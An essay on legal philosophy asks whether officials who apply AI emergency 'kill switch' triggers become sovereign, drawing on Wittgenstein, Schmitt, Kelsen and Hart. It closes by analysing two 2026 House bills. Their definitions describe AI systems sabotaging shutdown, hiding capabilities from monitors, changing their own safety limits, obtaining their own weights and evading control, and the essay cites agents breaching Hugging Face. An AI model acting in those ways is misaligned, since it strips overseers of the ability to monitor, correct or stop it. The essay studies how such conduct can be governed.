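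These philosophers may seem just to insist on what the sceptic denies. Kripke considered the view that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic state we cannot explain in other terms, and he found it desperate because it leaves that state a mystery. His complaint has some force, since we would like to know how training gives people a standard of correctness and not only a habit. But the sceptic asks for a great deal when he wants a fact from which someone who shared none of our ways of going on could read off the answer. There may be no such fact, but it does not follow that "add two" leaves the next number open for those of us who have learned to add, and McDowell, Baker and Hacker seem to be right about that. Likewise, officials who make findings are interpreters of the trigger, but in a plain case they do not have to interpret it in Wittgenstein's sense.

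### The dispute among lawyers

In the 1980s some American legal scholars used arguments of this kind to show that legal rules constrain judges less than people suppose. Mark Tushnet, in "Following the Rules Laid Down" (1983), asked which two numbers come next in the series 1, 3, 5, 7. The answer is 9 and 11 if the rule is to list the odd numbers, 11 and 13 if it is to list the odd primes (counting 1 as a prime), and could be 25 and 18 under a complicated enough rule. Similarly, a judge bound by earlier decisions could find a rule that fits them and yields the result the judge wants. Tushnet thought that a shared understanding of a judge's role, rather than the rules themselves, keeps judges from deciding at random.

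In "Reconsidering the Rule of Law" (1989), Margaret Jane Radin argued against the traditional view that a legal rule exists before its applications and dictates them. Drawing on Wittgenstein, she argued that rules depend on people agreeing in practice about what counts as following them. She wanted to keep the rule of law but reinterpret it to fit this view.

Brian Bix replied in *Law, Language, and Legal Determinacy* (1993) that Wittgenstein's examples are the wrong ones for showing that law is indeterminate. Wittgenstein chose cases in which everybody agrees, such as adding two, and asked what that agreement consists in. He himself remarked that mathematicians don't come to blows over whether someone has obeyed a rule. Lawyers do disagree about this, and explaining why everyone writes 1002 after 1000 doesn't settle which side should win. Bix's point also rules out using Wittgenstein to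 prove that the law always has an answer.

Andrei Marmor, in *Interpretation and Legal Theory* (1992), and Martin Stone, in "Focusing the Law" (1995), objected to the idea that judges must interpret a law every time they apply it. If understanding a text always required an interpretation, understanding the interpretation would require another. We need an interpretation when something has made the meaning doubtful, and often nothing has. Timothy Endicott agreed in *Vagueness in Law* (2000) that scepticism about rules gives us no reason to think the law indeterminate. But he thought that vagueness does give us a reason in some cases, and that no legal system could get rid of vagueness.

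The critics have the stronger argument. Tushnet's series shows that a few examples, taken alone, can fit several sensible rules, which is a useful point about precedents. However, a statute contains words as well as a history of decisions, and to show that its words are just as open, he would have to rely on alternatives like 25 and 18, which trouble nobody. Tushnet and Radin are left with the claim that a rule needs a shared practice behind it. Their critics could accept much of that and would deny only that the practice replaces the rule, just as the custom of using sign-posts does not replace the sign-post.

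We can reject the regress without treating judges as machines. Lucy recounts that the American lawyer Jerome Frank complained in 1931 that some jurists had to deny both that judges need judgement and that they have any room for choice. We can reject both denials and still distinguish judgement from choice. Applying a rule always takes judgement, the ability that Kant described, but it leaves room for choice only in some cases.

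### What if the regress succeeds?

If all these replies fail and no rule ever determines what accords with it, the problem applies to the rules for parking, income tax and addition as much as to emergency triggers. It would then give us no reason to distrust emergency triggers in particular.

A critic of pre-authorization might reply that a mistaken parking ticket costs somebody a little money, whereas a mistaken finding could shut down a system that hospitals rely on, or leave a dangerous one running. This is true, but the critic is assuming that the minister can get a finding wrong, which would be impossible if no rule determined anything.

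The regress would also undermine the argument that pre-authorization hands the sovereign decision to the interpreter. The minister is the interpreter because a rule in the statute assigns the minister that role. If the sceptic is right, that rule is no more determinate than the trigger, and "the minister" could always have meant the minister for the first twenty findings and the developer after that. One could answer that power, rather than any rule, determines who actually decides, but that argument doesn't depend on the regress.

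### Have there been enough emergencies?

If shared practice is what stops the regress, the absence of a practice might be a problem. Wittgenstein denied that there could have been only one occasion in all history on which someone obeyed a rule. An AI emergency trigger might be used only once, and a bill that Congress has not passed has no findings under it at all. The order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 is little help as a precedent, because the government was not applying a published trigger. So someone might argue as follows:

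1. A rule has correct and incorrect applications only if there is a practice of applying it.
2. There is no practice of applying AI emergency triggers.
3. So the first finding under such a trigger can be neither correct nor incorrect.

This threat is more serious than the general regress because it applies to new triggers but not to parking regulations. It would also mean that a minister's finding could not be mistaken.

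The first premise is too strong. Wittgenstein was talking about the practice of following rules, not about each rule separately. He says a little later that he can invent a game which nobody ever plays, but he doubts that anyone could do so if mankind had never played any games. People who know chess can spot an illegal move in the first game of a new variant. Similarly, the words of a trigger are usually in use before the trigger is written. Engineers shut machines down every day, and they correct the trainee who has only switched off the screen. The first minister to ask whether a model has shut down can rely on that practice. If the model is still answering customers, a finding that it has shut down is mistaken, even if it is the first such finding.

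Other terms have less established practice behind them, such as "imminent catastrophic risk" in the FRONTIER Act. People have learned to judge whether a flood is imminent by watching rivers rise and comparing one year with another. But officials may all understand the Act's phrase and still have no common way of judging whether it applies to a model that has not yet harmed anyone. Wittgenstein thought that communication requires agreement "in judgments" as well as in definitions, and that we call something measuring partly because its results are fairly constant. If ten competent assessors share a definition of the phrase but only five find that it applies to the same model, they do not yet have a way to measure the risk.

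Even a phrase like this has plain cases. A minister who found an imminent catastrophic risk because a chatbot had misspelled his name would be wrong, even without a precedent to show it. The lack of precedents still matters, but less than the argument claims. Twenty findings would never rule out the eclipse, but they can rule out many sensible definitions, while a single finding rules out very few. The penumbra of a new trigger is therefore likely to be wide. Whoever makes the first finding will have unusual influence over it, because later officials will use that example to learn what the trigger means.

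Officials could practise without waiting for emergencies. A government could give several of them the same past or invented cases, ask each to make a finding independently, and then discuss the differences. Gomez and colleagues did roughly this when they applied their criteria to ten incidents. Kant thought that examples sharpen judgement, but he also warned that they seldom fit a rule exactly and can teach people to use rules as formulas. An official who has worked through ten cases may approach the eleventh by looking for the closest match among them. Officials who agree in an exercise may also disagree in a crisis, when a company's lawyers are calling them.

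Practice also requires that other people can see the findings and object to them. Wittgenstein pointed out that thinking one is obeying a rule is not the same as obeying it. Suppose a minister makes twenty findings in secret and nobody else examines the facts. Each finding may be right or wrong, but nobody can learn from them how to tell the difference, and the official who makes the twenty-first will be no better prepared than the minister was for the first.

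## Does the power to apply the trigger make the interpreter sovereign?

A minister who makes twenty findings in secret may get several of them wrong. If nobody can overturn the findings, developers have to obey the wrong ones too, and one could conclude that the minister has stopped applying the statute and started to rule. Carl Schmitt is usually cited for this view. His *Political Theology* (1922, English translation 1985) opens with the sentence "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception."

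The book contains two arguments that written law cannot do without such a person, and readers easily confuse them. In chapter 1 Schmitt writes about dangers so extreme that no law has described them. In chapter 2 his argument is about applying any law, so it would hold equally for a parking regulation and an emergency trigger.

After 1933 Schmitt became one of the Nazi regime's leading lawyers. Kumm, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *Is Carl Schmitt Still Relevant to Contemporary Public Law?*, say that few people who know his biography would call him a man of integrity, but that his legal arguments may still be worth engaging with. They add that he thought the point of concepts was to justify positions in particular political struggles. In the last years of the Weimar Republic, he himself argued that Germany's president needed broad emergency powers. A definition can serve a political purpose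 and still be right, so we have to look at the arguments.

### A danger that no law describes

Schmitt thought that legal rules presuppose ordinary life. Rules about contracts or elections work only where people can mostly move about, trade and expect tomorrow to resemble today. No rule applies to chaos, so someone has to decide whether conditions are normal enough for the law to work. In an extreme emergency they are not. Nobody can anticipate the details of such an emergency or the measures that will end it, so a constitution cannot specify when emergency powers may be used or what they are. At most it can name the person who may act. That person decides both whether there is an extreme emergency and what to do about it, and may suspend the entire constitution if necessary.

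Schmitt meant something much larger by "exception" than people who borrow the word often do. He wrote that police emergency measures and emergency decrees are not necessarily exceptions. For him, an exception involves authority unlimited in principle, so that the state remains while the law recedes. Taking one model offline for thirty days falls far short of that.

Lawmakers can often write emergency powers without foreseeing the details of the emergency. Nobody knows where the next serious fire will start or which doors will be locked, but a statute can let firefighters break down the doors of a burning building without also letting them ration food or postpone an election. Schmitt could rightly answer that a burning building is not an extreme emergency, but then his argument applies only to dangers that even a broad description would not cover. Waismann's examples suggest that such a danger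 is possible. Schmitt's argument also requires that one will arise and that the state will not survive it unless someone acts outside the law. He admitted that jurists cannot settle whether extreme exceptions could be banished from the world, and said the answer depends on one's philosophical convictions.

Suppose he is right about this, and a danger arises that the drafters missed, such as the model that helps people design pathogens but never resists a shutdown. The invented statute gives the minister no power over it. If the government acts anyway, whoever gives the order may well be Schmitt's sovereign. But that person need not be the minister, and the order does not come from interpreting the trigger. Somebody could have given the same order without the statute. Chapter 1 is an argument that no trigger can provide for everything, so the better an emergency fits the trigger, the less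 the argument applies to the person who interprets the trigger.

Schmitt discussed a real trigger, Article 48 of the German constitution of 1919. It let the president take "necessary measures" if public security and order were considerably disturbed or endangered, and for this purpose suspend seven listed articles on basic rights. The Reichstag, the parliament, could demand an end to the measures. Schmitt observed that the constitution divided control over when the president could use the power, as liberal constitutions usually do, but left the power itself unlimited.

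Most German constitutional lawyers disagreed with Schmitt about the power. George Schwab, who translated Schmitt's book, explains in his introduction that they read the list of seven articles as a limit, so the president could not touch any other article of the constitution. Schmitt replied that the list limited only the suspension of basic rights and did not narrow the phrase "necessary measures". He went back to the drafts and found that different committees had written the two sentences. As in the dispute over Cicero's treaties, the question was whether a list of some things excludes all others, not whether public order was "disturbed". The president's freedom under Article 48 depended heavily on how people read the sentences about his powers, and the drafters could have written those sentences differently without changing the condition.

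Even on his own wide reading of Article 48, Schmitt did not think that it made the president sovereign by itself. In a book on dictatorship published the year before *Political Theology*, he had distinguished a commissarial dictator, who suspends the constitution in order to restore it, from a sovereign dictator, who abolishes it to make room for another. He classed the president as commissarial. In *Political Theology* he wrote that if the president could use Article 48 without check, it would give him a power like that of the French king under the restored monarchy, who had been sovereign. That is a significant condition, and Schmitt's general argument includes a similar one. He says that the person whom the constitution names is clearly the sovereign if no controls apply to what that person does.

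### What a ruling adds to a rule

In chapter 2, Schmitt turns from emergencies to legal decisions in general. He argues that because rules are general and cases are particular, whoever applies a rule has to add something that comes neither from the rule nor from the idea of justice behind it. The rule also leaves open who should decide, even if it specifies how. Schmitt thinks John Locke missed this when he said that the law gives authority. Finally, a court's decision binds people even when it is wrong. Schmitt takes this to show that a decision has force independent of any reasons for it, and he concludes that from the point of view of the rule, the decision "emanates from nothingness".

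Schmitt borrowed an illustration from Thomas Hobbes. We might say that the saddler's art is subordinate to the rider's, because saddles exist for riding, but nobody infers that every saddler must obey every rider. Similarly, Schmitt thought that jurists who arrange laws in a hierarchy have not yet explained which people must obey which others, and that this is what matters in practice.

Schmitt is right that every decision adds something to the rule it applies, but the addition may only be a detail. If a minister orders a model offline for seventeen days, starting at six on Tuesday evening, the statute sets neither the length nor the start time. Similarly, if I promise to return your book on Friday and bring it round at noon, I choose the hour, but the promise still binds me. A more significant addition is a choice about whether the rule covers the case. The minister has to make that choice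 in the hospital case, but not when a model locks its operators out. Schmitt's argument therefore supports the stronger claim, that the interpreter chooses whether the rule applies, only in some cases.

His point that rules do not specify who applies them holds for rules like "models must not resist shutdown", but an emergency trigger normally includes words that do specify this, such as "the minister may order the model offline". Everyone usually knows who the minister is, although rivals sometimes both claim the office, and such disputes can wreck a state. Insisting that someone must have decided who the minister is even when nobody disputes it restarts the rule-following regress.

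Schmitt is right that a decision can bind people even when it is wrong, since they have to obey mistaken judgments until a higher court reverses them, and sometimes no higher court exists. But he calls these decisions wrong and faulty, and a ruling can be wrong only if there was a better answer. If decisions came from nothing, there would be no better answer. Schmitt has shown only that the force of a ruling does not depend on its being correct. He more or less says so himself, since he treats the correctness of a decision and the authority of the person who makes it as separate questions, and thinks authority is the more important of the two.

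### Another judge

Ten years earlier, Schmitt had written a short book about correctness, *Gesetz und Urteil* (*Statute and Judgment*, 1912). *Carl Schmitt's Early Legal-Theoretical Writings*, by Vinx and Zeitlin, describes the debate it entered. Orthodox German jurists held that the statutes contained an answer to every possible case, which a trained lawyer could extract by logic. In 1906 Hermann Kantorowicz mocked them by describing an official who sits alone with a statute book and an excellent thinking machine, and can solve any case by a technique that only he understands.

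Schmitt agreed that this was a fantasy. A judge who claims to obey the legislator's will must first work out what that will is, and cannot then cite his own conclusion as proof that he worked it out correctly. The legislature could not help by ordering judges to conform to the statute, because that order would not specify which interpretation conforms.

But the young Schmitt did not conclude that judges may do as they like. As Vinx and Zeitlin explain, he rejected Kantorowicz's view that the law sometimes runs out and leaves judges to make it. He thought that in practice judges in hard cases were aiming, often without realising it, at decisions that other people could have predicted. He therefore held that a ruling is correct if another judge, meaning the typical trained lawyer of the time, would have ruled the same way.

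In the hospital records case, the minister finds that the model resisted, and the words of the statute fit that finding about as well as the opposite one. Under the 1912 test, we compare the minister's finding with what other trained officials would have found. If nearly all of them would have found that the model was shutting down properly, the minister's finding is wrong by a standard that the minister does not control.

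Schmitt's test of 1912 seems hard to square with *Political Theology*, because a sovereign whose decisions are correct only when his colleagues would have made them too seems to be just an official. Schmitt's defenders can reply, at least for chapter 1, that the test belongs to settled times. Schmitt said in 1912 that a statute relies on the existing habits and moral opinions of the people who live under it, and judges can predict one another because they share these and have had the same training. In a real breakdown, there may no longer be a typical colleague whose decision could serve as the standard.

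The reply does not help with chapter 2, where Schmitt also discusses legal decisions on ordinary days. The best way to reconcile the two books is probably to read the earlier one as being about what makes a ruling right, and chapter 2 as mostly about what makes it binding. Schmitt can then keep both views, but anyone who uses chapter 2 to attack emergency triggers has to accept that a finding may bind everybody and still be a mistake.

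The test of 1912 has faults of its own. An agency whose staff had all drifted away from the statute together would pass it easily. The test is also somewhat circular if every judge decides by guessing what the others will do, since they are guessing too. Drivers can settle on the left or right side of the road this way, but neither side is the correct one. The test works only if most judges also have reasons for their rulings besides predictions about other judges. And for a new AI trigger, the typical trained official might not exist yet. If only a dozen people in the country understand the evidence, and six of them work for the developer, it is unclear whose likely verdict the minister should try to match.

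### Who should guard the constitution?

In 1931 Schmitt argued that the president, not a court, should be the guardian of the German constitution. Hans Kelsen, an Austrian jurist who had provided much of the theory behind Austria's constitutional court and had served on it as a judge, answered him the same year. According to Clemens Jabloner's account in Jacobson and Schlink's collection *Weimar*, Schmitt thought that the president stood above the parties and had a direct connection with the common political will of the German people. He thought judges were unsuitable because their job did not include passing political judgment on what a legislature had done.

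Kelsen denied that we can separate the two jobs like this. A legislature creates law when it passes a statute, but it also applies the constitution. A judge who applies that statute to a case also creates law for the parties. Both activities involve decision, usually more in legislating, but they differ only in degree, and Kelsen readily accepted that a constitutional court has a political character.

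Kelsen's reply is particularly effective because Schmitt had already supplied its main premise. Chapter 2 of *Political Theology* claims that every legal decision contains something that no rule dictated. If that is true, judges have been making such decisions all along, and the fact that constitutional cases require them is no reason to keep judges out. If it is true of only some legal decisions, the chapter claims too much. Kelsen pointed this out. Schmitt could say that constitutional cases contain so much more decision than others that they belong outside the courts, and he may be partly right, but then he too is arguing about degree.

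Kelsen's favourite example is of one official ordering another to arrest somebody. However exact the order is, the second official still has to decide when, where and how to make the arrest. Yet nobody thinks this discretion makes the second official sovereign.

In *Pure Theory of Law* (1934), Kelsen compared a legal norm to a frame. Several readings may fit inside the frame, and a decision that adopts any of them is lawful. A legal scholar can say which readings fit but not which of them is right, because choosing among them is a matter of policy. In the hospital case, the finding that the model resisted and the finding that it was shutting down properly both fit inside the frame. A finding that a model has shut down does not fit if the model is still answering customers.

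The wider the frame, the more the interpreter begins to look like Schmitt's sovereign. A minister who must find that a model "resists an instruction to shut down" has some discretion in borderline cases, but much less than one who may act against any model that presents "unacceptable risks". If the legislature wrote "whenever the minister thinks it desirable", almost any finding would fit within the frame, so the frame would serve little purpose.

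Kelsen also thought that the president was a strange choice of guardian. Parliament and the government are the bodies most likely to violate a constitution, and in Germany the president was part of the government and held the powers in Article 48, so he would have been judging his own measures. Schmitt worried that judges who decide political questions would soon become politicians themselves. That worry is reasonable, and familiar from supreme court appointments, but it is hard to see why it should lead us to trust a politician instead.

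In the second edition of his book (1960), Kelsen accepted that a body with the last word can issue a decision outside the frame and that the decision will still be valid law. This seems to give Schmitt much of what he wanted, because it is unclear in what sense there is a frame if the final interpreter can step outside it whenever it likes.

### The bishop and the scorer

Benjamin Hoadly, the Bishop of Bangor, had put the difficulty more memorably two centuries earlier, in a 1717 sermon to King George I. He said that whoever has "an absolute authority to interpret" laws is truly the lawgiver, not the person who first wrote or spoke them. The American lawyer John Chipman Gray later quoted the remark to support his view that the law consists of what the courts lay down, and it has been popular with sceptics about legal rules ever since.

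Hoadly was not a sceptic, and he did not think that anyone had the authority he described. In his sermon, he argued that Christ was the Church's only lawgiver and had left behind no interpreters whom Christians must obey absolutely. His remark about lawgivers implies that bishops who set themselves up as such interpreters would be claiming to have taken Christ's place. It shows what follows if a person's authority to interpret is absolute, but it does not settle whether that authority is absolute.

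Hart's answer in *The Concept of Law* concerns interpreters whose authority is merely final. He describes a game whose players know the scoring rule, keep count themselves and usually agree. When disagreements become a nuisance, they appoint a scorer and accept the scorer's rulings as final. The scoring rule does not change, and the scorer has a duty to apply it. A player who shouts that the ball crossed the line is still applying the rule unofficially, not predicting what the scorer will say. If the ball crossed the line and the scorer says it did not, the ruling counts, but the scorer has made a mistake.

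In the game of "scorer's discretion", the scorer's word is the only rule, so no ruling could be a mistake. Hart thought people might enjoy such a game if the scorer were fairly consistent, but it would be a different game from one with a scoring rule that the scorer must apply. Sceptics who say that the law is whatever the final court says it is have confused the two games. They notice that nobody can overrule the scorer and infer that there is no rule for the scorer to get wrong.

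Schmitt would probably not be impressed by this, since the model has to stay offline even if the minister was mistaken. Hart himself granted the sceptic that when the highest court has ruled, calling its ruling wrong does not change anybody's legal rights. Knowing that the minister was mistaken is of little use to the developer that day, but it may be of more use later. If the minister was mistaken, engineers who say so in public are saying something true, legislators have a reason to amend the Act or find another minister, and the official who handles the next case has a reason not to repeat the mistake. None of that would make sense in scorer's discretion, because the minister's finding could not be wrong there, even if it was unpopular.

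Hart also thought that players will tolerate a few plainly bad rulings, but that if the scorer keeps ignoring the rule, they will either stop accepting his rulings or find that they have been playing the game of "scorer's discretion" for some time. The same could happen to a trigger. Suppose that over two years the minister finds "resistance" only in models belonging to companies that have criticised the government, that nobody else can see any resistance in them, and that everyone goes on complying. The statute would still contain the word "resists", but the word would no longer make any difference. We could discover this only by looking at the findings and how people responded to them, not by reading the statute.

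Hart conceded that a court sometimes has to answer a question about its own powers that no existing rule settles, and that its authority to answer becomes clear only after people accept the answer. In such a case, he wrote, "all that succeeds is success". This is close to Schmitt's view of how authority works, but Hart confined it to the fringe of the law. He explained that courts succeed in this because they have built up prestige by visibly following rules in the great majority of their work. If that explanation is right, a minister using an untried AI trigger is badly placed to claim extra powers in the same way, because there is no record of rule-governed findings to draw on, although frightened people may accept the claim without one.

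### What the argument needs

We can now set out the argument that pre-authorization makes the interpreter sovereign.

1. Somebody has to judge whether a case meets the trigger, and the interpreter does so.
2. Nobody else can overturn the interpreter's finding.
3. The interpreter also decides what to do after making the finding.
4. There is no limit on what the interpreter may then do.
5. Nobody can remove the interpreter or take the power back.
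6. Anyone who holds a position like this is sovereign.
7. So the interpreter is sovereign.

The argument is valid. Kelsen would have objected to the sixth line, because he thought that jurists should get rid of the concept of sovereignty altogether, and modern liberal constitutions do not recognise a sovereign, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* notes. But a person with all the powers in this list would be alarming whatever we called them. The first line is true of every trigger, whatever its wording. So whether the argument is sound depends on the four lines in between, which people leave out when they move directly from the need for judgement to the sovereignty of the judge.

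Could they drop some of the four, starting with finality? In the invented statute, a court reviews the minister's order within ten days and can lift it. If that review is genuine, the minister has decided only what happens until then. This does not make the court sovereign instead. It has the final say on the order, but it cannot order any model offline on its own initiative. It has to wait for the minister to act and for someone to bring a case.

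Whether the interpreter is sovereign also depends on its power over the consequences. Suppose a harbour closes whenever the national weather service issues a storm warning. Nobody can overturn the warning that day, and it may cost shipping companies a lot of money, but the forecaster cannot tell ships where to go. A legislature could design an AI trigger the same way, with a technical panel making the finding and the response either fixed in the statute or left to somebody else.

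A football referee shows why the argument needs unlimited scope. The referee's decisions on the field are final, the referee chooses between a warning and a red card, and the players cannot replace the referee at half-time. The referee therefore has finality, power over the consequences and security of office, but is still not sovereign, because the most a referee can do to anybody is send them off. The referee could be called sovereign over the match, but if the claim about AI triggers means only this, it is much smaller than it first appeared. The smaller claim would still matter, because a power can be dangerous without being sovereign. Taking a model offline for thirty days, for example, could seriously harm a hospital that relies on it.

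The Roman dictator had very wide powers, but by tradition he held them for no more than six months. Schmitt counted him as the original commissarial dictator. Someone who must return power on a known date, or whom a legislature can vote to dismiss, holds it under conditions set by others.

So the argument needs all four lines, and a written trigger can make each of them false, at least on paper. It can provide for review, separate the finding from the response, list the permitted measures, and set a date on which the power ends. The drafters cannot abolish finality, because some body will always be the last to rule, but they can keep that body from also holding the other powers. The wording of the trigger does not settle whether judges would overturn a minister's finding during an emergency, which depends on the courts.

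Schmitt anticipated this kind of drafting and wrote that time limits, mutual controls and lists of powers would make the question of sovereignty less significant without eliminating it. The limits are also rules that somebody has to apply. If the statute forbids a second thirty-day order on the same facts, somebody must judge whether the facts are the same, but it need not be the minister. The argument for the minister's sovereignty becomes plausible again only if the minister also has the final say about the limits, for instance because the statute requires review within ten days "where practicable" and lets the minister decide what is practicable. A drafter who wants to avoid creating a sovereign should worry about phrases like that at least as much as about the definition of "resists".

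Schmitt could also reply that a desperate minister will ignore the limits. That may be true, but a minister who ignores the statute is not exercising a power the statute gave. This reply falls back on the argument of chapter 1, which is about what governments do when the law has no answer, or when they no longer care what the answer is. That argument gives no reason to think that writing a trigger moved the sovereign decision anywhere.

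A more practical worry is that whoever interprets the trigger usually has other powers too. The order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 was an export letter, and even if a narrow AI trigger had existed, it might have left the government's export powers unchanged. In his 2005 foreword to *Political Theology*, Strong cites the political theorist William Scheuerman's warning that the United States already had enough emergency powers on its books, with no end date, to let the executive act freely in every part of the country's life. If that is right, the statutes together may limit the president very little, even if each one restricts the powers it grants.

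Other powers can also disable a check. Article 48 let the Reichstag cancel the president's measures, so the lines about finality and removal looked false in Germany. In July 1930 the Reichstag voted to cancel two emergency decrees that the government had issued to get its budget through. But another article let the president dissolve the Reichstag, and President Hindenburg did so the same day. The government then issued expanded versions of the decrees before voters had elected a new Reichstag that could object.

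## What would officials have to judge under the AI emergency bills of 2026?

On 23 July 2026, members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bills that would each give a cabinet secretary emergency powers over AI models. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, which would require classifying a past event. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could act after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", which would mostly require predicting what will happen.

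Congress has passed neither bill. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. That bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

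On 19 November Trahan outlined a revised version that would also let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards (Broadband Breakfast, *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?*, 2026). Ten days later she had not released the full text (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The July texts are the only complete ones so far. The bill was still a proposal on 2 December, when Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reported on a debate about it. A new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, with Democratic majorities in both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors can change the wording when they reintroduce it.

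### Four kinds of incident

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. It lists four kinds of covered incident:

1. Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one.
2. Conduct by the system that a developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
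3. Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a mechanism for monitoring it or shutting it down.
4. A "loss-of-control scenario".

None of these counts if it occurs during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its weaknesses.

A loss-of-control scenario is one in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The drafters give examples such as disobeying instructions where the stakes are high, changing its operating rules or safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and obtaining its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

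The figures of ten deaths and $100 million apply only to unintended conduct. The other kinds of incident require no deaths or damage, and a loss of control does not have to be dangerous. Suppose a shop uses a chatbot to answer questions about deliveries, but training has left it with a tendency to keep customers talking for as long as possible. Nobody intended that goal. If the model behind the chatbot cost enough to develop, the Secretary could truthfully determine that a covered incident had occurred.

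The drafters did not define "goal", so officials would have to decide whether the chatbot has a goal or, as one could argue, only a habit. Officials can observe only what a system does and writes. They would have to infer its goals from that, as we do with people, but with much less experience.

The Secretary would probably not issue an order against the chatbot. The bill, like the invented statute, permits an order without requiring one, and any order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". Because the bill defines a loss of control so widely, this clause has to be the main limit on the Secretary. Somebody must also judge whether an order is proportionate.

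The clause on concealment requires concealment "by such technology", but the clause on shutdown instructions does not specify who or what must interfere with them. Cicero's reasoning about Rome's treaties implies that interference by anyone counts, including a night engineer who unplugs the wrong cable. Lord Kenyon's warning applies here too, since the drafters may have assumed that everyone would think of a machine interfering with the instructions. This wording also would not settle the case of the hospital records.

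The clause on conduct "unintended by a developer or operator" has a different ambiguity. It could mean that one of them did not intend the conduct or that neither did. If a criminal gang uses a model to attack a power grid and twelve people die, the gang, as operator, intended this but the developer did not, so the clause would cover the attack only on the first reading. A short redraft would remove the ambiguity.

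Redrafting would help less with concealment. A system that sends its monitor a two-line summary of a thousand actions has left out nearly everything, but we would not normally call this concealment unless the purpose was to keep the monitor ignorant. Officials would need evidence about why the system wrote so little, and even a complete log of its actions might not provide it.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'* describes the bill as granting power over systems "deemed capable of causing catastrophic harm". The bill's text requires an incident to have occurred, not just a capability for harm, but the incident need not be catastrophic.

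The Secretary would make the determination through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom has to agree. Every year, the Secretary would have to update the definitions of which companies and which systems the bill covers. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the agency would also decide which incidents count. But the clause that lets the Secretary rewrite definitions does not mention incidents, so the official interpreting the trigger would control only part of its wording.

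### A risk that is "present or impending"

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model, defined as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. The Secretary would first have to find that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk".

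That sends us to the definition of a catastrophic risk. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that what the developer does with the model will contribute materially to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. And the incident must involve the model in one of these ways:

- The model gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
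- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or a user.

The drafters excluded risks posed by information that people can already get elsewhere, risks from lawful activity by the federal government, and harms to which the model did not materially contribute.

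If we read the definition literally, the word "imminent" adds nothing. A risk is present if it exists now, even when the harm is a long way off. Someone who starts smoking at twenty has a present risk of dying of lung cancer at seventy. On this reading, the Secretary could suspend a model today because of a disaster that might happen in ten years.

The rest of the bill counts strongly against this reading. The largest developers would have to hire outside assessors to check whether they have reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's benefits to outweigh it. That standard makes sense only if Congress expects models to stay in use with some catastrophic risk remaining. On the literal reading, the Secretary could suspend a model that had just met the standard. The assessors would also have to refer a model to the Secretary if it fell below the standard "in a manner that poses an imminent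 catastrophic risk", which would be an odd qualification if every catastrophic risk were imminent.

The better reading, then, is that the definition requires the harm to be near or already under way. The drafters do not specify how near. An initial order lapses after 45 days at most, which weakly suggests that they were thinking of weeks or months. Legislators could remove much of this doubt about meaning by adding a time period to the definition.

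The bill gives no figure for a "material" risk either. Suppose the Secretary's advisers agree that a model has a one in a thousand chance of causing a billion-dollar loss in the next month. Some officials would call that risk material because the loss would be so large, while others would call it immaterial because the loss almost certainly won't happen. They could still disagree even if they knew everything about the model.

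Even the figures need careful reading. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office gives the casualty threshold as "50+ deaths or serious injuries", but the bill requires more than fifty. An incident with exactly fifty victims would meet the summary's threshold but not the bill's. This is a minor error, since officials would have to follow the bill.

The Commerce Secretary must put the finding in writing, with its factual basis and the main reasons for it. A technical assessment is required only if the Secretary has published methods for making such findings, and it must apply those methods. Nothing in the section on emergency orders requires the Secretary to publish any. An initial order needs only a "preliminary determination", not the full finding. In deciding whether frontier models are dangerous, the Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security,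 a new official whose job is to understand those models, but may disagree with the advice.

If the bill passed, the phrase "imminent catastrophic risk" would also matter outside the Commerce Department, because no federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on that ground except by using this power. That partly addresses the worry that an interpreter who lacks one power will use another instead. However, somebody would still have to judge an order's real ground. The government could defend an order like the one that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 as an export measure unrelated to catastrophe.

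### The breach of Hugging Face

Whoever wrote the definitions in the AI Kill Switch Act probably did not have in mind the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The copy of the bill that Lieu's office published is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) calls the Act a direct response to such incidents, which may be true of the decision to introduce it.

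The breach is a useful test of the bill's wording. Unlike the invented examples of open texture, it is a real event that occurred after the drafters had finished the bill but before they could publish it. Asianet Newsable reports that the sponsors then announced that the bill was intended to address the breach, so we can check whether its wording does.

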